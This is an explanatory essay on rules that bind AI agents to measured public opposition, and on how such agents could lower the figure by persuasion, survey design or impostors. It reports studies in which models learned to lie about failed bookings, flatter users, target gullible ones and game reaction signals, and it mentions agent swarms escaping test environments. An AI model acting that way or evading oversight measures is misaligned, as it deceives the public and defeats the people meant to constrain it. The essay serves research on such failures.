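# AI systems shaping the public opinion that is meant to constrain them

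## Binding AI agents to what people oppose

An opinion limit is a rule that forbids AI agents from taking an action when measured opposition to it passes a set level. AI agents are programs, now mostly built on large language models, that act for a person or a firm with little step-by-step instruction, for example by sending messages, running code or placing orders. Measured opposition is the share of a defined population that opposes the action, according to a stated method such as a survey. The simplest limit would bar agents from doing anything that more than half of adults oppose.

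The idea belongs to a wider body of work in AI ethics and democratic theory that looks to the public to set limits on what AI may do. Its weakness is that an agent that reaches a limit can try to reduce public opposition instead of changing its conduct. Agents are often well placed to do this, because many people now talk to AI systems and read what they write. Once measured opposition falls below the threshold, the act becomes permissible, regardless of why opposition fell.

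### Why anyone wants such a limit

Part of the demand comes from designers who would rather not choose an AI's values themselves. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses the term "social choice ethics" for any scheme in which a machine takes its values from an aggregate of people's values, and he gives three reasons why designers favour it. They may not want to impose their own values on others, they may not want to think about ethics at all and prefer to leave it to society, or they may expect better results from many people's values than from a few people's.

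Binding AI agents to what people oppose appeals to everyone else because it gives them a veto. It is easier for eight billion people to agree that agents must not do a particular thing than to agree on what agents should do for the world. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) treats collective consent as a screen, in which society rules out the indefensible options and someone else later chooses among the rest. The guardrails of autonomous systems are among the paper's motivating cases.

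### Proposals and pilots

The most detailed plan for tying AI agents to mass opinion is in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines the "will of humanity" as everyone's considered preferences about possible futures, so far as those preferences determine what people voluntarily do. It proposes to store these preferences in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement about the future, such as a rule against harming animals unnecessarily. Each cell records how well the statement fits what that person wants. The data would come from online platforms where participants write statements and vote on one another's, provided that they vote freely and understand the effect of their votes.

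An agent would then use the table as follows. It generates candidate actions. A language model predicts the impact of each one, and a further query rates, from −1 to 1, how far that impact agrees with each item. In the simplest version the score of an action *a* is

score(*a*) = Σⱼ Wⱼ · yⱼ(*a*),

where yⱼ(*a*) is the rating of the action against item *j* and Wⱼ is the public's combined support for that item, also between −1 and 1. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Konya and colleagues tried the scoring on a few example prompts with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and call these toy experiments.

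This proposal would have the agent maximise public approval. If every available action is unpopular, the agent still takes the least unpopular one, whereas an opinion limit would stop it. The nearest thing to a limit in the proposal is a licence for artificial general intelligence, under which nobody could lawfully release such a system unless its agreement with the will of humanity stayed above a threshold. The licence would govern whole systems rather than single acts.

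The plan also requires far more votes than people could cast. Konya and colleagues calculate that if each person on Earth contributed one item and everybody spent every second of a year voting, at ten seconds a vote, they would fill 0.04% of the table of votes. They propose using models to predict the missing votes. An opinion-based limit on a busy agent would face the same shortage, so it would have to rely on predicted opposition or on rules for broad classes of acts. In an appendix, co-author Aviv Ovadya worried that the phrase "will of humanity" suggests a single coherent set of goals, and that talk of a "signal" might lead people to think a poll is enough without deliberation.

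Other projects gather opinion without connecting it to an AI system. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) runs public consultations on AI called Global Dialogues. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, CIP announced a round on how much leeway agents should have and where their limits should lie, prepared with a forum that includes Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, Meta and Microsoft. CIP reports that the amount of oversight people want often correlates with whether their society tends to trust institutions or technology companies, which suggests that a single worldwide figure would hide differences between societies.

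The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom Gardels quotes in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, wants something closer to a list of prohibitions. She calls for a global consultation on what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would first interview people and produce a draft within months, which live online deliberation and then citizens' assemblies would correct. She cites earlier pilots, including one in 2023 in which the AI company Anthropic and CIP drew up principles with roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes that method as a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern the model. But the exercise was held only once, and it gave people no way to stop the model from doing something they came to oppose later. Landemore also notes that a small internal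 team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

Binding AI agents to what people oppose is still a proposal, and no deployed system is known to work this way. Baum wrote in June 2024 that few AI systems used social choice ethics of any sort, and that those few were mainly for research. Arguments about how such a limit would fail therefore rely on theory and on evidence from similar cases.

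### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Anyone who builds such a limit has to decide who counts, how to find out what those people think, and how to combine their views into one verdict. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

It is hard to define who has standing, meaning whose views should count. Konya and colleagues would consult all of humanity about systems that affect everyone and only the affected people about local ones, but someone must then decide whom a system affects. Children, future generations and animals are also candidates for standing, and AI systems may be too. Baum points out that if AI systems had standing, anyone able to copy software could create a majority.

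Whether a survey measures approval or opposition can change what AI agents are allowed to do, because some people have no view. Suppose 40% approve of an act, 35% oppose it and 25% cannot say. A rule requiring majority approval would block the act, while a rule blocking only what a majority opposes would allow it. An opinion limit counts opposition, rather than approval as Dong and colleagues do, so undecided people make it less likely that an act is blocked.

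Software can also speak for people, but the results then depend on the software. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes AI representatives that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a group discussion. In 5,947 simulated discussions, groups of these representatives, each acting for a persona, divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. The researchers measured each persona's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that persona wanted. Personas had more influence when their representative was instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. They also had more influence when their representative spoke later or used Claude Opus 5 as its underlying model. The researchers assigned all of these factors at random, so the differences in influence did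 not come from what the personas wanted.

Those personas were themselves simulated, so the size of the effects among real people is uncertain. In a separate experiment with 746 human participants, people preferred the representatives to giving their input to a single AI model, but most would rather have taken part in person. In an earlier trial, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions on how to govern swarms of AI agents, a topic chosen because swarms had repeatedly escaped test environments and got into other companies' systems. All 1,000 ended at the earliest possible round because the simulated personas were so easily satisfied. A limit on AI agents based on simulated personas like these could miss opposition that real people would voice.

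The obvious way to aggregate people's views is with a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option separately, treat all voters alike, treat options alike when every voter values them equally, and never reject an option because it gained approval. But a threshold rule's verdict doesn't depend on who objects. It is the same whether forty per cent opposition comes from mildly annoyed people across the population or from one group that the act would ruin.

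Their alternative gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Roughly, a group that makes up a fifth of the population can block an option that none of its members approves of and all of them rank in the worst fifth of the options. A more extreme version would give each individual a veto. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which a social taboo forbids highly capable autonomous systems to affect anyone who has not consented beforehand. Such a rule would block many harmless acts. It would also be harder to weaken by changing people's opinions, because the agents would need the consent of every person affected, whereas a majority limit stops holding when a few people in the middle change their minds.

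The public cannot use the limit itself to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. As Baum argues, these choices determine the public's verdict, so using that verdict to settle them is circular. Designers who adopted the limit to avoid imposing their own values still have to impose some of them when they make these choices.

### An invented example

Suppose that agents may not do what more than 50% of adults oppose, and that the act in question is reading a customer's private messages to decide what price to offer. All the numbers here are made up. Of all adults, 80% know that agents do this, and 65% of those who know oppose it. The other 20% have not heard of it, and 30% of them say they oppose it when a survey asks. Measured opposition is then

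0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 30 = 52 + 6 = 58%,

and the limit forbids the act. Five kinds of change could bring the figure below 50.

| What changes | Illustration | Measured opposition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The act | Agents ask permission first; 45% of those who know of the new practice and 20% of the rest oppose it | 40% |
| Attitudes | Opposition among those who know falls from 65% to 54% | 49.2% |
| Awareness | Only 50% of adults know of the act | 47.5% |
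| The question | The survey asks about "personalised offers", and opposition falls ten points in both groups | 48% |
| The sample | Half of the respondents come from the group that has not heard of the act | 47.5% |

The limit was meant to change what the agents do. Only the row in which the act changes achieves this; in the others, the agents still read private messages. Attitudes can shift for good reasons, such as when people learn that a fear was unfounded, and a lower figure is then legitimate. But the calculation uses only the new number, not the reason it changed.

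The rows for awareness and for the sample both end at 47.5%, so someone who saw only the headline result could not tell whether fewer adults knew what the agents were doing or the survey had reached the wrong mix of people. A random sample of 1,000 also has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

Measured opposition also differs from considered opposition, the opposition people would express if they knew the relevant facts and had time to weigh them. If the 20% who have not heard of the act would react like everyone else, opposition would rise to 65% once they learned of it. But they might react differently, because people who follow AI news may differ from those who don't in more than what they know. The 58% figure depends on the conditions under which it was measured, and someone could change several of those conditions.

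### Who might do the shaping

Outsiders are the most familiar threat. A political campaign, a trade association or a foreign government can use AI to push opinion for or against AI, and a competitor might well want to increase opposition to a rival's agents. Baum adds that people could hack the system that records opinion or try to influence its designers, and Konya and colleagues expect bots to join the consultations to skew them. A rule built into the agents does not restrain any of these outsiders.

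Developers can also influence the result less visibly. They may write the question and choose the sample, and Baum warns that a biased scheme could give its designers a show of legitimacy, as sham elections do for authoritarian governments. Developers also tend to know what their agents have done before anyone else does, which gives them control over what the public learns. When agents can shape the opinion meant to constrain them, this control is the developers' most important power, because public awareness of an act can by itself decide whether the act stays forbidden.

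The agents themselves are the central case, and existing proposals give them a surprisingly direct role in measuring the opposition that is meant to bind them. Konya and colleagues imagine, as the extreme form of their design, an agent with two heads, one that constantly talks with people to sense their will and one that acts on it. They also sketch a version in which a single language model predicts the effects of its own actions, fills in the votes that nobody cast and scores the result. They regard this as an advantage, since the oversight would improve along with the model. But such an agent could also lower the measured opposition without changing anyone's mind, by guessing the missing votes in its own favour. They list the corruption of human will as an open problem, because the more power the signal has, the more anyone with an interest in the outcome gains by influencing the people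 behind it.

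## Why a bound agent can gain by changing opinion instead of conduct

Suppose an opinion limit forbids an act that would be worth 10 to an agent, measured by the agent's own objective. A substitute that nobody objects to is worth 4. If the agent attempts the forbidden act, it is blocked and gets 0. A publicity campaign that would bring opposition below the threshold would itself subtract 3 from the agent's total. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example.

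| What the agent does | Payoff if it can influence the limit | Payoff if it cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts the forbidden act | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the substitute | 4 | 4 |
| Campaigns, then attempts the act | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 − 3 = −3 |

An agent does best by campaigning if it can influence the limit. Otherwise, campaigning would only waste the 3, so the agent switches to the substitute, the change of conduct that the limit was meant to produce.

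If the campaign succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent falls back on the substitute when it fails, the expected payoff is 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − 3, or 1 + 6*p*. This exceeds 4 when *p* is greater than 1/2. Repetition makes the campaign much more attractive, because the agent can run it once and then perform the act many times. Over *n* occasions, if opposition stays down, the campaign is worthwhile as long as it reduces the agent's total payoff by less than 6*n*. With a thousand occasions, that limit is 6,000.

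### Influenceable and riggable processes

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out a general version of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They consider an agent that acts on what it has learned about its goal so far while it is still learning. The goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every complete history of what the agent did and observed. For each complete history *h*, a learning process assigns a probability P(*r* | *h*) that *r* is the right reward function.

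The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but has no hand in making it. Formally, there must be a fixed rule *q*(*r* | *e*), giving the probability of each reward function in each possible environment *e*, such that for every history

P(*r* | *h*) = Σₑ *q*(*r* | *e*) · P(*e* | *h*).

The agent's actions can change what it learns about the environment, the factor P(*e* | *h*), but *q* does not depend on those actions.

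Unriggability is a weaker property. It requires only that the agent cannot push the result in a chosen direction on average. Write *r̄*(*h*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *h*) · *r* for the average of the reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, at every stage *m* of the agent's history, the sum

Σₕ P(*h* | *m*, π) · *r̄*(*h*)

comes out the same whatever policy π the agent follows from there. If some policy changes the sum, the process is riggable.

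Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks either the mother or the father which career to aim for and takes the answer as final. It is easier to do well as a banker than as a doctor, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the process is sound depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | From asking the father | The process is |
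| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree; banker and doctor are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

If the parents agree, the child can ask either of them and learn an answer that was already settled. But if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child chooses the answer by choosing whom to ask, and learns almost nothing.

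With all four combinations equally likely, the child cannot improve the odds by choosing which parent to ask, but the choice can still change the answer. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. For the process to be uninfluenceable, that family would need one right answer, whichever parent the child asked. But asking the mother makes the answer banker and asking the father makes it doctor, so no rule *q* can satisfy both.

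This kind of influence can do harm even when it leaves the averages unchanged. In a second example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, white's victory is the goal half of the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A regulator who checked only whether an agent had changed the average verdict would miss this kind of manipulation.

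A theorem in the paper shows that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. It also shows that for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, that has the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same optimal behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because the constructed process may contain reward functions that nobody intended. In the career example, when both parents say banker, the reward function is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The chess player would also still lose deliberately, since the optimal behaviour stays the same.

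Under a riggable process, an agent may also knowingly choose an action that scores lower than another under every possible reward function. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 for either career. A child who knows both parents' answers still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father scores 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by the banker's measure (10 against 9) and by the doctor's (1 against 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice under an unriggable process, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

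They also ran the career example as a small simulation, in which an agent moved about a grid and learned by trial and error over 1,000 runs. It could collect money or a stethoscope, or ask a parent by walking to their square, and it gave both careers equal weight until it had asked. When the mother was certain to say banker, the agent still walked over to ask her before collecting the money, ending with 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have had by going directly. When both parents were certain to say doctor, it asked neither and took the money.

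### From parents to polls

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about agents that learn goals. One way to extend their results to an opinion limit is to treat the limit as selecting between two reward functions, one that gives a reward of 10 for the act because the limit allows it and one that gives 0 because the limit blocks it. The survey result determines which applies. An agent that knows young adults tolerate the act and older ones oppose it, and that has some say over who is polled, is in the position of the child whose parents disagree and who can choose which one to ask.

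The other results also carry over. The campaign in the opening example is a certain loss in Armstrong's sense. If the limit allows the act, the agent gets 7 instead of the 10 it would get without campaigning, and if the limit blocks the act, it gets −3 instead of 0. The agent campaigns anyway, because the campaign determines whether the limit allows the act. An agent that expects a poll to go against it, and so keeps the act off the questionnaire, is like the agent that took the money without asking either parent. This works whenever the limit allows acts on which nobody has measured opinion.

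Polling a random sample of the whole population would stop an agent from choosing whom to poll, but not from changing what those people think. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process which lets humans modify it while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for an opinion limit, which is appealing because it changes when people change their minds. Agents could not influence a limit permanently fixed to last year's survey, but it would soon stop representing what people think. Armstrong and colleagues propose a goal based on what people would have said if the agent had not acted. This avoids freezing opinion but requires a way to find out what people would have said.

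### People who come to approve

In the career example, the parents' answers are fixed in advance. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an agent whose actions change the person who evaluates them. The usual mathematical model of an agent has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state for the person, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the agent's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

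Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob would hate this and scores it at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further showing at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him the theories at every step gives a running total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system built to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, using his views at each step, will therefore convert him whenever it plans for more than two steps.

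Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. They prove that long planning horizons tend to produce such incentives. Their theorem covers cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance, and the person never changes back. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the best average reward per step is even slightly higher after the change than without it.

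Shortening a system's planning horizon removes influence that is rewarded only after a long time, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, wins attention at once and loses trust only later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

Bob's system earns its reward directly from his approval, whereas an agent under an opinion limit earns its reward from the act and needs people only to stop objecting. The arithmetic is much the same, with an early loss followed by repeated gains. Both cases also have the awkward result that the people concerned may be sincerely content afterwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers would also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, so their model, like a survey figure, cannot show why people changed their minds.

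### Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

One can often tell whether such an incentive is possible without calculating payoffs. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) represents an agent's situation as a diagram, with nodes for its decision, its utility (the quantity it tries to maximise) and everything relevant in between. Arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it benefits from the way its decision affects that variable. More exactly, under every optimal policy, the agent could face some situation in which its expected utility would differ if that variable alone responded as though the agent had decided otherwise.

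A control incentive on a variable is possible if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the utility through that variable. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer who wants good test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer may have an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but no arrow leads from the decision to illness, so the lecturer can't have an incentive to control it.

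Their case of a social media system that selects content for clicks is closer to an opinion limit. The content affects users' opinions, and those opinions affect what users click on, so the system may have an incentive to control opinion. It may do better, for instance, with more emotional users whose clicks are easier to predict. For an agent under an opinion limit the chain is one link longer:

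agent's decision → public opinion → verdict of the limit → agent's utility.

Passing the test shows only that an incentive is possible. If the campaign in the opening example cost 8 instead of 3, the diagram would be the same, but campaigning would yield 2 and the agent would choose the substitute. The diagram is more useful for showing which arrows one could cut to remove the incentive. The first arrow, from the agent's actions to opinion, is hard to cut because agents that deal with the public affect what people think of them. For the content selector, Carey and colleagues would cut a later arrow by rewarding the clicks predicted from users' original opinions. In an opinion limit, the corresponding arrow runs from opinion to verdict, and cutting it would remove the limit itself.

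### Selection without intent

These models describe agents that do whatever best serves their objective. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the same behaviour can arise in agents that do no planning. The paper calls an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and pursued if the agent behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden, and a small change in the training method can reveal it.

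In one test, Krueger and colleagues had agents play a game against their own previous moves. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. The researchers trained the agents to maximize only their score on the current move, so the agents should never cooperate, and under ordinary training they almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop, a common technique in which many agents train side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. None had been trained to look ahead, but those that happened to cooperate scored better, so the outer loop copied them. In a variant without selection, a standard learning algorithm cooperated persistently in three of five runs because it treated a correlation between its past and present moves as a benefit of cooperating.

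Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Adding the outer loop made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner and made readers' interests drift faster and further. Some drift was certain because they had built it into the simulation, but the outer loop's selection increased it once the recommender predicted more than about 60% of clicks correctly.

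A developer runs an outer loop when it tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one that gets the most work done. Suppose one version happens to describe its actions in a soothing way, and the people it deals with object less. That version is blocked less often, completes more tasks and becomes the next release, even if nobody at the company knows why it did well.

Selection for lowering opposition is weaker when all the versions share one national limit. If the soothing version lowers opposition across the country, its rivals benefit just as much, so it gains no advantage in a side-by-side comparison. Krueger and colleagues saw something similar when they rotated their agents through one another's environments, so that any later benefit from an agent's actions went to the next agent. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training,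 but it did not work in the news simulation. Selection should therefore be strongest where each version faces its own public, as when limits are set city by city or customer by customer. It could also happen over time under a national limit, if a developer keeps changes that were followed by fewer blocks.

### Models trained on people's reactions

Experiments with language models have since shown that this kind of training can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed and users reacted badly when told, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with views of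 any kind, including extreme ones. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful acts that users were considering, which made them more likely to go ahead.

The finding that matters most for an opinion limit is that a model can learn to target the few people it can manipulate. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users in a therapy setting gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged them in things like drug use, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Public tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. An AI could use the same approach against a limit that depends on majority support. In the earlier example of private messages, the limit would lapse if eight people in a hundred changed their minds.

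Williams and colleagues also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

They had designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their results show what training does with such feedback but not how many people would give it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from real users. Meta trained versions of its chatbot to win "Love" reactions, the heart symbol that users can attach to a reply, and compared them on at least a million live prompts each. The version trained most strongly to win hearts received 28% more of them, a small absolute rise from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand replies, and its helpfulness score fell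 by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model had learned to game this signal by saying goodbye, sometimes in reply after reply. Nothing in the test suggests that this changed anyone's opinion.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) deals with opinion more directly, by training models to win simulated elections. A model wrote two campaign statements for a real candidate, twenty simulated voters chose between them, and the model then trained on the winner. In one version of the method, it also learned to predict the voters' comments. A Llama model with eight billion parameters trained this way won 54.9% of contests against its untrained version. Although El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful, the share of its statements that a checking model classed as disinformation rose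 from 5.08% to 6.41%, or about one extra statement in 75. Populist rhetoric rose from 23.0% to 25.0%.

El and Zou found a similar pattern in sales pitches and social media posts. The exception was the Llama model's posts, which became more engaging while the share with disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method, so winning people over does not always require more falsehood. They checked the trained model against real people's choices only for sales, where participants preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 cases. The election results depend on simulated voters, who chose between messages and were not asked whether they had changed their minds about a policy.

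### Do present models have aims that distant?

A sceptic could accept all of these results and still doubt that they are very relevant to opinion limits. The models learned tricks that were rewarded within a conversation. Shifting public opinion takes months, and the reward comes only after a survey has recorded the shift and the act is permitted under the limit. If present models don't pursue rewards that distant, the incentive shown in a diagram will not affect their behaviour.

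The evidence on planning mostly supports the sceptic. Williams and colleagues trained models over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and predict that manipulation will become more effective as methods for long tasks improve. The models' written reasoning traces don't reveal a hidden plan either. Nearly all the justifications for harmful advice in the traces were based on the user's own well-being. Some traces contained explicit discussion of deceiving users for their own good, but Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

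The objection makes it unlikely that a current chatbot is quietly running a campaign to lift a limit. It has less force against selection, because agents in Krueger's game accepted a loss now for a later gain without having any aim beyond the current move. It doesn't apply to developers, who can plan years ahead and who decide which versions of an agent to keep and what those versions tell the public. Where a limit relies on quick reactions, such as complaints or a rating at the end of a conversation, the delay that the objection depends on mostly disappears, and Han's chatbot needed no distant aim to learn what earned hearts.

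It is harder to say how strong the effect would be under a limit based on national surveys, because none of these experiments tied an agent's limits to public opinion. A direct test would give agents some profitable acts that a simulated public opposes, let them talk to that public, and survey it every few rounds. Researchers could then compare how many agents try to change the public's opinion instead of their own conduct when their conversations can affect the survey and when they cannot.

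## Goodhart's law applied to measured opinion

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An opinion limit makes measured opposition a target. If a survey finds 58% opposition to reading customers' private messages and nothing depends on the result, it is fair evidence that the practice troubles people. But if agents lose business whenever opposition passes 50%, a fall to 49% is weaker evidence that the practice has improved, because the agents had reason to lower the figure by other means.

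Campbell's law deals with social statistics in particular. The social scientist Donald Campbell held that the more weight a number carries in public decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more its use will distort the social process it was meant to monitor. For example, a school judged by its test results can falsify the scores by altering answer sheets. It can also spend the year drilling pupils on the test, in which case the scores are genuine but no longer show how well the school educates its pupils.

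### False counts and misleading opinions

An opinion limit can fail in both of these ways. Call the share of people who actually oppose an act at the time of the survey held opposition. The amount by which a survey understates considered opposition then splits into two parts:

considered − measured = (held − measured) + (considered − held).

The first part is an error in the poll, and the second is the gap between people's present and considered views. The table applies this split to the example of private messages, with considered opposition assumed to be 65%, the share opposed among people who already know of the practice.

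| Situation | Measured | Held | Considered | Error in the poll | Gap in opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has interfered | 58% | 58% | 65% | 0 | 7 |
| The survey reaches too many people who have not heard of the practice | 47.5% | 58% | 65% | 10.5 | 7 |
| Fewer people know of the practice | 47.5% | 47.5% | 65% | 0 | 17.5 |
| A misleading campaign wins over some of those who know | 49.2% | 49.2% | 65% | 0 | 15.8 |

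A better sample would correct the skewed survey and bring the figure back to 58%, so the limit would hold again, but it would not undo the effect of the misleading campaign. A pollster who interviewed every adult and recorded every answer correctly would still find 49.2%, and the agents could keep reading messages. The same is true whenever persuasion succeeds, because it lowers actual opposition along with measured opposition.

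An honest campaign that corrected a false rumour would produce the same poll result, although it would bring held opposition closer to considered opposition. To tell the two campaigns apart, someone has to estimate considered opposition, or the harm the limit was supposed to prevent, without asking people what they think now.

### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise them.

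Regressional Goodhart arises because a measure equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the most extreme measurement tends to pick an extreme error with it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the case of private messages, suppose the firm that runs the agents can choose among 20 survey designs, all equally defensible. They differ in things like question order, interview method and weighting, and their results scatter around 58% in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. Choosing the lowest result therefore gives, on average,

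58 − 1.87 × 3 ≈ 52.4%.

Nobody has changed their mind, and no interviewer has falsified an answer. Even if the firm used the same survey design 20 times, each with a new random sample of 1,000 people, and published only the lowest result, that result would be about 55%.

With opposition at 58%, this trick seldom lifts the limit by itself, because the lowest of the 20 designs falls below 50% only about 7% of the time. If the designs scattered around 54% instead, the lowest would fall below 50% about 85% of the time. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because a statistician who knows how large the errors are can allow for them. But someone who sees only the published survey cannot know how many other designs the firm tried.

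In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among the versions of message reading that firms normally consider, those that meet less opposition may also be less intrusive, such as reading only messages addressed to the firm. An agent that searched thousands of versions for the one with the least opposition might choose one so technical that few respondents understand the description and most say they have no view. Opposition might then be 5%, even if this version exposed more private information than any of the usual ones.

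Another form, causal Goodhart, occurs when a measure rises and falls with a goal but does not affect it, so changing the measure leaves the goal unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against an imperfect score, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a scoring model may learn to favour length, and a system trained on its scores will write longer answers that are no better. With private messages, customers who find that they have been overcharged complain, and their complaints turn other people against the practice, so high opposition is a sign of overcharging. If the agents learn to soothe everyone who complains, opposition falls but prices stay the same.

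Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately games the measure. The agents, or a firm acting for them, could join the survey by posing as ordinary adults who don't mind having their messages read. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models it studied as too weak for such strategies and noted that its findings might not hold for systems capable of them. Two years later, models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to recognise gullible users, which was a step towards that capability.

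The 20 designs and the impostors make the poll inaccurate. In the extremal and causal examples, the poll accurately measures what people think, so a better poll would give the same result.

### When optimising a measure does harm

Goodhart's law leaves open whether optimising a measure is merely useless or makes things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied this with a simple model,

M = G + ξ,

in which each option has a true value G and a score M, and ξ is the error in the score. Optimising means keeping only the options with the highest scores and making that group ever smaller. Under a weak Goodhart effect, stricter selection stops improving the true value. Under a strong one, it makes the true value worse. Which of these happens depends on how the values and errors are distributed.

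| True value | Error | Average true value as selection gets stricter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal distribution | Normal distribution | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential distribution | Rises, then levels off (weak effect) |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options (strong effect) |

The difference comes from the tail of the error distribution, which covers rare, extreme errors. An option may get an extraordinary score through merit or through error. When errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that merit still matters. Under a power law, huge errors are much more common, so the top-ranked options owe their scores almost entirely to error and have only average merit. The final choice in this example is no worse than a random one, so the harm is only relative to stopping earlier.

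Selecting only the highest-scoring options can be counterproductive even when score and true value are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with heavy-tailed errors, this can happen when the fraction kept is less than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation across all options. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

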